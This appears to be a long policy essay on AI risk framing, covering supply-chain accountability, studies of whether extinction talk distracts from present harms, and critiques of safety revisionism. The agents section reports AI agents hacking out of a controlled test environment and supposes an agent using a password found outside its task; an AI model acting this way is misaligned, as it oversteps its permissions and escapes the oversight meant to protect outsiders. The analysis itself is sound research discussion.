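Ball and Ramakrishnan mostly side with Narayanan and Kapoor. They write that there is "no such thing as a safe model per se", and add that their case holds even if O'Keefe is right about some models. In one of their examples, a developer has a highly capable agent with no knowledge of secret biological data and a much weaker model with some. Combining the two could create serious danger that separate tests of each model might miss.

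But they don't conclude that the law should regulate only uses, because users can do little to detect dangerous properties that a model developed during training. The duties they have in mind for large developers could cover security, staff and internal use of models as well as the models themselves. Safety can therefore depend on the setting while the developer remains responsible for much of it.

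Engineers in other industries have learned from disasters that safety depends on the conditions of use. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) compares AI development with such disasters and argues that framing risk as a property of the model shows this lesson has not been learned. It draws a parallel with the space shuttle Challenger, where people lost their understanding of the temperatures at which it was safe to fly, and a type of rocket seal that had held in warmer weather failed on a cold morning.

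### Agents with no malicious user

The phishing argument works because an attacker hides the incriminating part from the model. An *agent*, a system that uses a model to pursue a goal by calling tools and taking actions, often gathers the relevant information as it works. Suppose an agent finds a password for a computer unrelated to its task and uses it. Nobody hid anything from the agent. Its tendency to act this way comes at least partly from the model, and testers can look for the same tendency in many settings.

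Rescorla (2026) warns in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that AI systems can misbehave badly even when nobody is attacking them. Kahn (2026) writes in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* that the agents in the July incident hacked their way out of a controlled environment while OpenAI was evaluating them. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weakest in such cases, which they had largely not examined.

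The harm a model can do still depends on its setting. Buytaert points out that a model can write a command to delete a database, but the permissions people have set determine whether the command runs. *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident*, in the newsletter Contraptions, reports that sceptics see the July attack as an ordinary security failure involving poorly isolated software and exposed credentials. However, Buytaert's claim that people decide what a model can reach is only partly true of an agent that can break out of its enclosure. Such an agent's reach depends on its hacking ability as well as its permissions, so assessors have to examine both.

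In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor make developers and deployers primarily responsible for preventing accidents, but treat an escaping agent as a case of misalignment, in which a system acts against its developer's or user's intentions. They call catastrophic misalignment speculative because nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero, and they put the main defences against it outside the model too. They also expect an organisation to notice a badly behaved system in minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. The July attack shows that the testing stage, which they rely on to catch bad behaviour, can itself harm outsiders. It doesn't refute their claim that catastrophic misalignment is speculative, because the attack was not catastrophic.

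Accountability is simpler when there is no malicious user to blame. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) argues that autonomous agents only seem to leave nobody responsible, because people, including developers, decide how closely to supervise them. If a developer's own agents cause damage during a test, the developer is also the deployer, so it can't blame another company.

### How responsibility gets lost along the supply chain

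Most AI products reach the public through several organisations, and the people who build the parts often think that somebody further along should deal with any harm. The main evidence comes from *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022), published in *Big Data & Society* in 2023. David Gray Widder of Carnegie Mellon University and Dawn Nafus of Intel Labs interviewed 27 people who build AI. They included staff from eight companies, both small start-ups and multinationals, four university researchers and seven open-source contributors.

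The researchers recruited the 27 interviewees through public email addresses, existing contacts, paid services and referrals, and all but one were men. The study therefore shows how some developers reason about responsibility, but not how common that reasoning is.

Participants readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but they nearly always saw dealing with it as a job for someone outside their own team. Widder and Nafus trace this to *modularity*, the practice of dividing software into self-contained parts so that someone working on one part can ignore the details of the others. Engineers had come to ignore the people affected by their software in the same way.

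The explanations varied with a participant's place in the chain. One who worked far from any final product compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer turns the pipes into gun barrels. He said he didn't know how to stop the harm "because I didn't make the gun". Another, who built translation demonstrations from existing components, did not take full responsibility for the framework he had used and thought "the final responsibility" lay with the client who deployed the service. A third led a technical team making virtual-reality software for defence companies and worked close to its users, but even he was glad that programme managers stood between him and them.

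Companies reinforced this attitude. One engineer said that nobody above him had given him time to think about responsible AI, and others described passing ethics paperwork to contractors. Bias and privacy got more attention, partly because laws and scandals had made them familiar and partly because engineers could treat them as separate technical tasks. A researcher on military AI worried much more about measurable bias inside a weapon than about bias in his customers' choice of targets.

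Some participants did cross these boundaries. The only woman in the study described a client that wanted software to track garment workers, some of whom worked from six in the morning until nine at night. She had watched the videos, and her team gave the project low priority until the client went away. Another team removed parts of its face-detection tools that would have made it too easy to identify individuals. Customers could still build that function, but with more work.

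The developers' excuses resemble Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Both rest on the premise that someone who builds a general tool can't foresee every use, which is often true. But the developers concluded that because they didn't know the setting, they had no responsibility for it, and that doesn't follow. The face-detection team didn't know every use of its tools either, but it still made a bad use harder.

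The interviews also predate ChatGPT and mostly concern engineers who have little direct contact with the public. A large developer that now runs its own model for millions of users can monitor their accounts, so it has less excuse for not knowing how its model is used than a volunteer who contributes code to an open-source project.

Other studies reached similar conclusions. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) found that developers committed to preventing harm still assigned the main responsibility to users. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment, in which poor record-keeping makes it hard to find the point of failure or the company able to fix it. *No One to Blame* (2026), a review, lists the spread of responsibility across organisations as one of the conditions that prevent accountability for AI.

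Blame can also pass from the last company involved to the individual user. In *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025) cite the line under ChatGPT's answers that warns of mistakes and advises users to check important information. They accept that a lawyer who files invented cases deserves a penalty, but object to using such warnings in place of safer design.

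*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains why the organisation at the end of the chain may not know what risks it has taken on. Suppliers may keep what they know confidential or not realise they have created a risk, or the risk may appear only when several suppliers' components work together. In the hiring case, the laboratory might not have disclosed that its model misinterprets career gaps. The software firm might add a scoring rule that seems harmless by itself, and only the supermarket's rejected applicants would experience the combined effect.

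Widder and Nafus consider three remedies:

- **Records that travel with the software.** Each company would add what it knows to a *model card*, a document describing a model's limits and intended uses. This is the easiest to introduce because it leaves the division of labour alone, but it gives affected people no say.
- **Stronger links between companies.** Customers would question their suppliers about training data and labour conditions, and contracts would set out obligations. Harmful uses would become harder, though not impossible.
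- **No separation between builders and users.** Developers would work with the people a system affects from the beginning. One team spent 19 months in weekly meetings with community health workers to create a patient intake form, a pace that few investors would accept.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* would keep the organisation using the system primarily responsible, but divide the remaining responsibility according to each company's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm. The supermarket would then answer first to a rejected applicant. The software firm would answer for its scoring rule, and the laboratory for any weakness it knew about and failed to disclose.

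## Whether capability framing draws attention away from present harms

Most of the engineers Widder and Nafus interviewed thought somebody else should deal with the harm their software did. Critics of capability-centred framing say it makes this attitude easier to hold because it gives the richest companies and the best-known researchers a more dramatic danger to work on. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on public debate about risk, quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that made the complaint: "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

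Harding and Kirk-Giannini explain how attention could move away from present harms if a research field took catastrophic harm from future systems as its subject. A study of a biased hiring tool would then belong to the field only if somebody could show that it also reduced the chance of a catastrophe. Funders and colleagues would give it the lowest priority without judging how much harm it might prevent. They also warn of "safety-washing", in which developers talk about safety while resisting effective regulation. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue for this mechanism but don't measure it.

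The public, researchers and developers could each lose interest in present harms independently, and there are studies of all three groups. None of the studies tests capability-centred framing directly. They compare news about human extinction with news about bias, the field of AI safety with that of AI ethics, or what developers publish about social harms with what outsiders publish. These comparisons are imperfect substitutes because capability tests can cover present harms, such as phishing, and because a person can worry about extinction without thinking capability thresholds are useful.

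### The public

The best evidence on public opinion comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. They randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read none. To keep the writing style the same across groups, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

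Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be if they happened. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, enough that a few would look statistically significant by chance, so they also calculated P values adjusted to correct for this. By convention, a result is statistically significant if its P value is below 0.05. The table shows the effect of the existential-risk headlines.

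| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
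| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe. They mostly either increased worry about immediate harms or had no detectable effect on it. Participants in the third experiment thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, regardless of what they had read.

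One result fits the critics' claim. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the adjusted P value narrowly missed the significance threshold. The third experiment was larger and didn't reproduce this result. Its estimate and unadjusted P value of 0.45 imply a plausible range from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, which excludes a fall as big as the earlier one. The two experiments also differed in that half of the second sample was British and each of its participants rated only one statement of each kind. On balance, a few alarming headlines probably don't make people care less about bias or lost jobs.

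Warnings about extinction could still affect what institutions do. A participant can rate both kinds of harm nine out of ten, whereas a government institute with a fixed budget has to take money from one project to pay for another. Hoes and Gilardi did force a choice by asking some participants to rank outcomes, but they based their conclusion on the separate ratings. The headlines also didn't displace other reading, because the control group read nothing. In a newspaper, a story about extinction takes up space that an editor could have given to a story about a faulty benefits system. The participants were also paid volunteers who read five headlines once, while the officials, editors and grant-makers who set agendas hear from lobbyists, advisers and colleagues for years.

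In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" reducing alertness to present problems. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), similarly treats the experiments as evidence against a simple effect on individuals, but leaves open the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also reports the opposing view of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

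### What happened to policy and funding in 2023

Some early evidence about institutions comes from 2023, when catastrophic risk from AI first became front-page news. In March an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful models, and in May leading scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside those of pandemics and nuclear war. If talk of catastrophe crowds out all other concerns, the effects should have appeared in the following months.

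Present harms mostly did not lose attention in 2023. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as catastrophic misuse. In August the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, roughly four times as much per year as its previous grant of $570,000 over five years. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" also rose after the spring.

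There were also signs that capability framing drew attention away from present harms. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November, three of the four round tables on risk covered catastrophe-related subjects. The organisers said that existing national and international processes were better suited to addressing bias and misinformation. In a simple statistical model of the search data, more interest in existential risk was associated with slightly less interest in copyright, but most of the other effects were indistinguishable from zero.

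*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, broke the critics' argument into two steps. The first is that talk of existential risk has certain effects, such as leading politicians to focus their bills on future AI. The second is that these effects come at the expense of addressing present harms. The analysis found both steps largely unsupported. It added that attention to an enormous risk may spread to smaller ones, because thinking about how a catastrophe could happen requires considering many routes to it.

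The 2023 evidence is weak, however. Foundations take months to decide on grants, so money awarded in August may reflect decisions made before the May statement. Funding for work on every kind of AI risk could also grow while the share going to present harms falls. The evidence stops at the end of 2023, before most companies had published frontier safety frameworks and the British government had renamed its AI Safety Institute.

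### Researchers

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used a language model to help pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight categories. When several institutions had worked on a paper, they divided credit in proportion to the number of authors from each institution.

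Companies' safety research was mostly about model testing and *alignment*, which means making a model behave as people intend. University work on bias attracted far more citations than company work on bias. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for terms related to high-stakes uses and risks, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. They found 67 company papers and 217 university papers, or 4 and 6 per cent of the respective totals. Only six company papers and 16 university papers dealt with behavioural problems such as flattery and persuasion, and none of these covered addiction or relationships with chatbots. They also searched for terms including hiring, recruiting and marketing, and found five company papers and 16 university papers in more than five years.

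The 4 and 6 per cent figures are shares of all the generative-AI papers, including the many that have nothing to do with risk, not of the 1,178 safety papers. They therefore don't show how researchers divide their attention between kinds of danger. The search terms are also narrow. The medical ones include "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so the search might miss a paper about wrong advice to patients.

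The small difference between the companies' and universities' percentages matters more for the critics' argument. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and the "ideology" of existential risk for the gaps, but they don't test this interpretation. Universities don't sell chatbots, yet they published almost as small a share of papers on these subjects as companies did. Companies also devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability as a whole, 16 per cent against 12.

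Strauss and colleagues describe a more ordinary obstacle, which is that outsiders rarely see the company logs that show how people use AI products and what goes wrong. A university researcher needs only an account to test whether a chatbot can solve a chemistry problem, but may have no data on whether it deepens loneliness. Published papers are also an incomplete record of what companies study. Strauss and colleagues cite press reports that Google DeepMind has held back research to protect its competitive position.

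Two other studies looked at whether people who work on catastrophic risk and people who work on present harms interact. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keyword lists to classify each paper as safety, ethics or a mixture, and mapped who had written papers with whom. In 83.1 per cent of collaborations, both authors belonged to the same category. Only 16.9 per cent of safety researchers and ethics researchers could reach each other through five or fewer co-authorship links, compared with 21.5 per cent when Roytburg and Miller assigned the labels at random.

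The separation is real, but some of the findings are less striking than they first appear. Roytburg and Miller emphasise that the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest routes between the fields, and conclude that contact depends on a handful of people. But the figure was still 53 per cent when field labels were assigned at random, so most of the concentration comes from the shape of the network, in which a few prolific authors connect the rest. Also, of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection, 51 per cent had used keywords from both lists.

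The separation between safety and ethics research also doesn't show that either is neglected. The twelve conferences published 2,874 papers purely on safety and 2,959 purely on ethics, which doesn't look like one field crowding out the other. But the comparison is biased, because two of the conferences exist for research on ethics and fairness. Paper counts also don't measure which field gets larger grants or has more influence with ministers.

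Roytburg and Miller mention another possible reason for the gap, which they call the scoping argument. Engineers complain that calls for justice or inclusivity are hard to turn into changes to a model or its training. If so, some engineers may neglect present harms because they don't know what to do about them, and might continue to do so even if nobody mentioned extinction again. Roytburg and Miller don't decide between this and the distraction argument.

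Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined what the papers say about the other field. They gathered 1,775 papers from the two main conferences on AI ethics, and 1,780 on AI safety from an existing collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each paper from 1 to 4 for how far it engaged with the other field's positions and how far it brought the two fields' ideas together. Papers with low scores on both scales counted as "disengaged", and these made up 95.4 per cent of the total. Only 163 papers fell into another group:

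- 72 set the two fields' concerns side by side without discussing how they conflict.
- 59 tried to connect the fields and worked through their disagreements.
- 32 rejected the other field's approach outright. Ethics papers did this more than four times as often as safety papers.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but their scoring would also count a paper about protecting a model from tampered training data as disengaged if it never mentioned ethics. Most papers in any science don't discuss neighbouring fields. The scores are also uncertain. When the two researchers scored 272 papers themselves, their agreement with the scoring model was only moderate at first, at 0.48 and 0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where they found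 those reasons convincing, so the higher figures don't come from an independent check.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's comparison of subjects is more relevant to the rejected job applicant. Only the ethics papers dealt with software that manages workers and with the lack of *recourse*, meaning a way to challenge an automated decision. Methods that involve affected people in design were almost entirely absent from the safety papers. If officials drew their advisers from AI safety alone, they would hear little about the hiring tool, but the study can't show whether officials do that. It also leaves out funding and lobbying, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suspect may be the main causes of open conflict between the fields.

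### Developers

The evidence of neglect is strongest for the companies that build models. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examines what these companies publish. The version presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026 covers 186 reports that developers issued when they released a model and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. Reuel and colleagues checked each one for seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance between groups of people, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. They scored each subject 0 for no mention, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result.

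The developers' own reports averaged 0.77, while third-party reports averaged 2.64. Labelling and moderation work appeared in 15 of the developers' 186 release reports (8.06 per cent).

The gap between 0.77 and 2.64 probably exaggerates how much less developers care. Reuel and colleagues found the outside studies by searching for papers that evaluated models on each of the seven subjects. An academic paper about bias was therefore included because it covered bias, and naturally scored well on it, while a developer's report was included because the developer had released a model, and scored zero on any subject it left out. Reuel and colleagues also scored how fully a report described an evaluation, not how good the evaluation was.

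The figure for labelling and moderation work is more significant. Outsiders can test a finished model for bias, but they can't learn from it how much a contractor paid the people who read violent material to train its filters. Outside studies hardly covered the subject either. When a developer leaves out this information, a labour inspectorate or a journalist has nothing to question the company about.

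Reuel and colleagues found that reporting had become less frequent and less detailed over time, especially on bias and the environment. Meta, for instance, described bias in detail for its early Llama models but mentioned it only vaguely for its most recent release in the sample. The decline was uneven. The table gives average scores for selected quarters.

| Quarter of release | Models | Bias | Sensitive content | Environment | Labelling and moderation work | All seven subjects |
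|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, third | 4 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 2.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 2023, first | 4 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 2023, third | 12 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 2024, first | 18 | 0.94 | 1.11 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.69 |
| 2024, third | 22 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.09 | 0.44 |
| 2025, first | 14 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| 2025, second | 22 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
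| 2025, third | 11 | 1.09 | 1.36 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.66 |

The overall average fell to 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025, its lowest point since early 2022, then more than doubled to 0.66 the following quarter. Reporting on bias and sensitive content accounts for much of the recovery, while environmental reporting kept falling. Some quarters contain only a few models, and the mix of companies changes from one quarter to the next, so neither the low point nor the recovery is a firm trend. The searches ended in October 2025, so the study has no data on the models of 2026, including those that prompted the most serious capability warnings.

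### Whether the framing caused the neglect

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from companies and non-profits that develop models. In the answers they quote, nobody says that work on catastrophic capabilities replaced work on social harms, and the interviewees gave other reasons.

One said that bias got reasonable consideration but was not a priority "given the current political climate", and that the company played it down. Another called the environment "a touchy subject" on which companies didn't want to look bad.

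One interviewee said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that business customers fear embarrassment, so they ask about toxic output and focus less on bias or unequal performance.

Several interviewees said nobody had good tests for most of these subjects. An interviewee from a non-profit developer lacked the researchers to do the work.

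The pattern of reporting fits these explanations fairly well. Sensitive content, which includes present harms such as hate speech, was on average the subject that developers and outsiders covered most consistently. If concern about catastrophe were crowding out present harms in general, it should have crowded out this one too. Sensitive content is easier to measure than most of the other subjects, and customers care about it.

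Ten interviews is a small sample, though, and people don't always know why their employer does what it does. The political explanation only partly fits the dates. Bias reporting had already dropped to 0.23 in the third quarter of 2024, before Donald Trump won the presidential election that November, and it recovered to 1.09 in the third quarter of 2025, when he was in office.

The timing is also a problem for the critics' argument. Environmental reporting fell from 2.25 to 0.50 between the third quarters of 2022 and 2023. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework only in December 2023, so frontier safety frameworks can't have caused that part of the fall. Reuel and colleagues, who also compared successive models from the same developer, however, place the significant drop after the third quarter of 2023. Bias reporting fits the critics' account a little better, because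 its average fell from 0.87 to 0.23 just after the Seoul summit of May 2024, where companies agreed to write such frameworks. But it had fallen further within a single quarter in late 2022, and again in the spring of 2023, before OpenAI's framework existed. Developers were also competing much harder by 2024.

The critics could be right even if every interviewee told the truth. If legislators were preoccupied with dangerous capabilities, they might never have required developers to report on bias or moderators' working conditions. A developer could then correctly say that no law required it to report on these, and the capability framing would be part of the reason no such law existed. None of these studies examined legislators, so none tested this explanation.

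A narrower version of the critics' claim seems better supported, in which the problem is the habit of judging systems by tests on the model. One interviewee said that bias depends on context and that "there are no evals" for it, meaning standard tests. A company that chooses what to report by what it can measure in a model will tend to leave out harms that arise only in use, whether or not anybody there believes in a coming catastrophe. OpenAI followed a similar logic when it removed persuasion from its list of tracked capabilities. This reliance on model tests is closer to what capability-centred framing means than talk of extinction is.

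Reuel and colleagues' own method has the same limitation. They deliberately left out harms that depend on how a model is deployed, partly because developers often don't know the setting in which their models will be used. The supermarket's hiring tool would not have appeared in their data even if its makers had published a full account of it.

### Evidence that would separate the causes

Nobody has yet measured reporting on both catastrophic risks and social harms to test whether the first displaces the second. Reuel and colleagues looked at joint reports with outside testers such as the UK AI Security Institute and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, but excluded these reports because they cover subjects such as biological weapons. Their data therefore can't show whether reporting on catastrophic risks grew as reporting on social harms shrank. Scoring the same release reports on both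 subjects would be a simple first step.

Two studies allow a rough comparison of three companies. In the audit of frontier safety frameworks described earlier, Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic highest and Cohere lowest. Reuel and colleagues' scores on social impacts reverse that order, as the critics would predict. Cohere averaged 1.0, while Anthropic averaged 0.51 and scored zero on the environment. But Google, which also has a frontier safety framework, had the highest average among the developers in their published sample, at 1.30. Three companies are too few to settle the question, and the two studies cover different periods. A comparison of all twelve audited companies that accounted for their size and customers would be more informative.

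Each of the suggested causes also makes a prediction that the others don't.

| Suspected cause | What should happen if it is right | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Concern with dangerous capabilities | In a single company, work on social harms shrinks as staff and computing time move to capability tests | Yearly budgets and staffing for both kinds of work |
| American politics | After January 2025, American developers cut reporting on bias and the environment more than developers elsewhere | Scores for the same developers before and after, by country |
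| Customers' demands | Developers report on a subject when large customers start to ask about it | Customers' questionnaires and contracts |
| Weak regulation | Reporting improves soon after a law requires it, and only on the subjects the law names | Scores before and after a new duty, compared with places that have none |
| Lack of tests | Reporting improves after somebody publishes a usable test | Publication dates of tests set against later release reports |

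The most useful of these records are the hardest to get, because only a developer knows how many people it moved from fairness to biosecurity work, and it has little reason to disclose the number. A regulator could ask for the figures without deciding which risk deserved more attention.

For researchers, the equivalent evidence is in funding decisions. Grant-makers could publish the proposals they receive as well as those they fund, so that others could see whether a funder began rejecting good proposals on present harms after it adopted a programme on catastrophic risk. The number of papers is a poor guide to this, because unfunded proposals seldom become papers.

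Hoes and Gilardi's method could be adapted to people who set agendas, such as legislative staff, grant reviewers and officials. Each participant would read a briefing on AI risk and divide a fixed budget. Some briefings would be organised by what models can do and others by who gets hurt, but all would describe the same incidents and include the same evidence. If people who read the capability briefing gave less to the investigation of hiring tools, that would be direct evidence that the framing diverts attention. This would test the choice that critics are worried about, but the result would need checking against real budgets because it would come from a single exercise with imaginary money.

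## Who decides which AI risks count

Legislative staff in the budget exercise just described would divide money between risks that someone else had already sorted. That sorting also influences whom they would call for advice, because each framing depends on a different kind of evidence.

Testing a capability requires access to the model, computing power, and the skill to get the best performance out of it. A developer's employees have all three, while outsiders get access before release only if the developer grants it. A harm report requires someone who suffered the harm and an institution with a duty to listen.

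Some failures are visible only to people with local knowledge. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) describe work on chatbots by their organisation, AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated decisions. Before regional elections in Germany, AlgorithmWatch found that the chatbots' safeguards against election misinformation did not reliably recognise and protect regional candidates, a failure that testers could notice only if they knew who was standing.

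Experts often also speak for the people at risk. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts rated how likely and severe each danger was and judged which groups were most vulnerable to it.

### What the critics object to

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published the pause letter in March 2023. The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about the harms of ever-larger language models. Three days later the paper's listed authors, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, rejected the letter in a statement from DAIR (2023), the research institute that Gebru founded.

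They argued that harms follow from what people and companies do with automated systems, and that talk of "powerful digital minds" credits software with choices that people made. They wrote that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders". This fits Bovens's definition, since only a person or organisation can explain its conduct. They wanted to require the companies building these systems to document and disclose their training data and model designs, but not to test for dangerous abilities.

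The pause letter, reproduced in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), said that society must not delegate decisions about AI to "unelected tech leaders". The four researchers quoted this approvingly and added that academics should not make the decisions either, because many depend on Silicon Valley's money. They wanted a say for migrants facing "digital border walls", workers traumatised by filtering models' outputs, artists whose work companies had taken, and gig workers. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters.

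Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, made a less hostile argument later that year in *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science*. They accepted that advanced AI could be dangerous. But they objected that governments were turning to a field with a narrow technical agenda, while companies that invested in that field were cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with existing harms. They argued that only a sociotechnical approach could limit both current and future dangers.

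Lazar helped to organise a meeting that November between AI safety researchers and specialists in fairness and accountability. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes the participants as coming from industry and academia, so the meeting did not include the people these fields study. A summary from Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society noted that much work on AI safety leaves out community advocacy groups, but left open what role they should have.

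### "Safety revisionism"

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research centre critical of the AI industry, compare AI companies' methods with those of established safety engineering. Their main concern is the military use of general-purpose models. They use "safety revisionism" to mean replacing traditional safety methods and terms with vaguer ones.

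The critics' comparison with nuclear power starts with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later pioneered formal risk analysis. Starr separated estimating a risk from deciding whether to accept it. Engineers calculate how likely an accident is and how much damage it would do. He thought that in a democracy their role ends there, and society decides through its institutions how much risk to tolerate. For nuclear power he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in daily life, and a far lower target for designers.

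Engineers set numerical limits on how often individual protective systems may fail, such as a valve that must close in an emergency. At safety integrity level 1, the least demanding, the system may fail 1 to 10 per cent of the times it is needed. At level 4 the range is 0.001 to 0.01 per cent. Khlaaf and Myers West contrast such figures with AI companies' claims that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe", which specify neither a probability nor what would count as a catastrophe.

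In tests, GPT-6 Astra's refusals failed in 8.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance. An engineer who treated each attempt as an emergency would rate that as safety integrity level 1. The comparison is rough, because the attempts were designed to succeed and OpenAI had other safeguards behind the refusals. But no outside body had set an acceptable failure rate for OpenAI.

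Khlaaf and Myers West also draw on Starr's distinction between two ways of valuing harm. One adds up the total damage, while the other gives extra weight to damage concentrated on one person, so that disabling somebody for a year is worse than disabling 365 people for a day each. Starr thought democracies use a mixture of the two. OpenAI's definition of severe harm counts only the total, so it doesn't account for the concentrated harm to an applicant whom the same scoring software rejects at every supermarket in town.

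The history is more complicated than Khlaaf and Myers West suggest. Starr, an engineer who worked to commercialise nuclear power, proposed the limit himself, and public institutions could then accept or reject it. AI companies' thresholds mostly aren't subject to that kind of public decision, which matters more than who calculates them.

Nuclear engineers can estimate an accident's probability from the failure rates of parts. Nobody has comparable data on how often criminals will misuse a new model, so a numerical limit on that risk could look more exact than the evidence allows. Different harms are also hard to add up. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists economic losses, physical injury, loss of trust and violations of rights among the risks of frontier AI, and finds little research on whether traditional methods of combining risks work for them.

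Loi and colleagues consider such false precision a political problem. Their target is longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions made today. They describe the reasoning as follows:

1. Researchers estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction, largely by asking experts for their opinions about something that has never happened.
2. They multiply it by the value of all the people who might otherwise live, a number so large that even a 1 per cent probability outweighs any harm confined to the present.
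3. A violation of somebody's dignity or rights has no comparable number, so it drops out of the calculation.

Focusing on extinction looks neutral because everyone opposes it, but the method used to choose which risks count favours one moral theory over others. Loi and colleagues add that this method may neglect dangers with complicated causes. For example, widespread rights violations could weaken democracies until governments were unable to cooperate against a catastrophe.

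Critics also cite evidence of influence. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with roots in the effective altruism movement, had directed $336 million to AI safety research, and in 2022 its fellowship programme placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that the funder had access, but not that the adviser changed any of Heinrich's decisions.

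The argument is stronger against longtermism than against capability tests. A mass poisoning would kill people alive now, so a government can justify testing for that danger even if it gives no weight to future generations. Loi and colleagues say they take long-term risks seriously, and they want systematic assessments that include affected people, with their limitations stated. Later events have undercut their claim that long-term risks never threaten companies' business, since OpenAI delayed its training runs in August 2026, partly because of Astra's hacking ability.

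### The British institute's change of remit

The British government publicly changed its list of AI risks. It set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech" but would study chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

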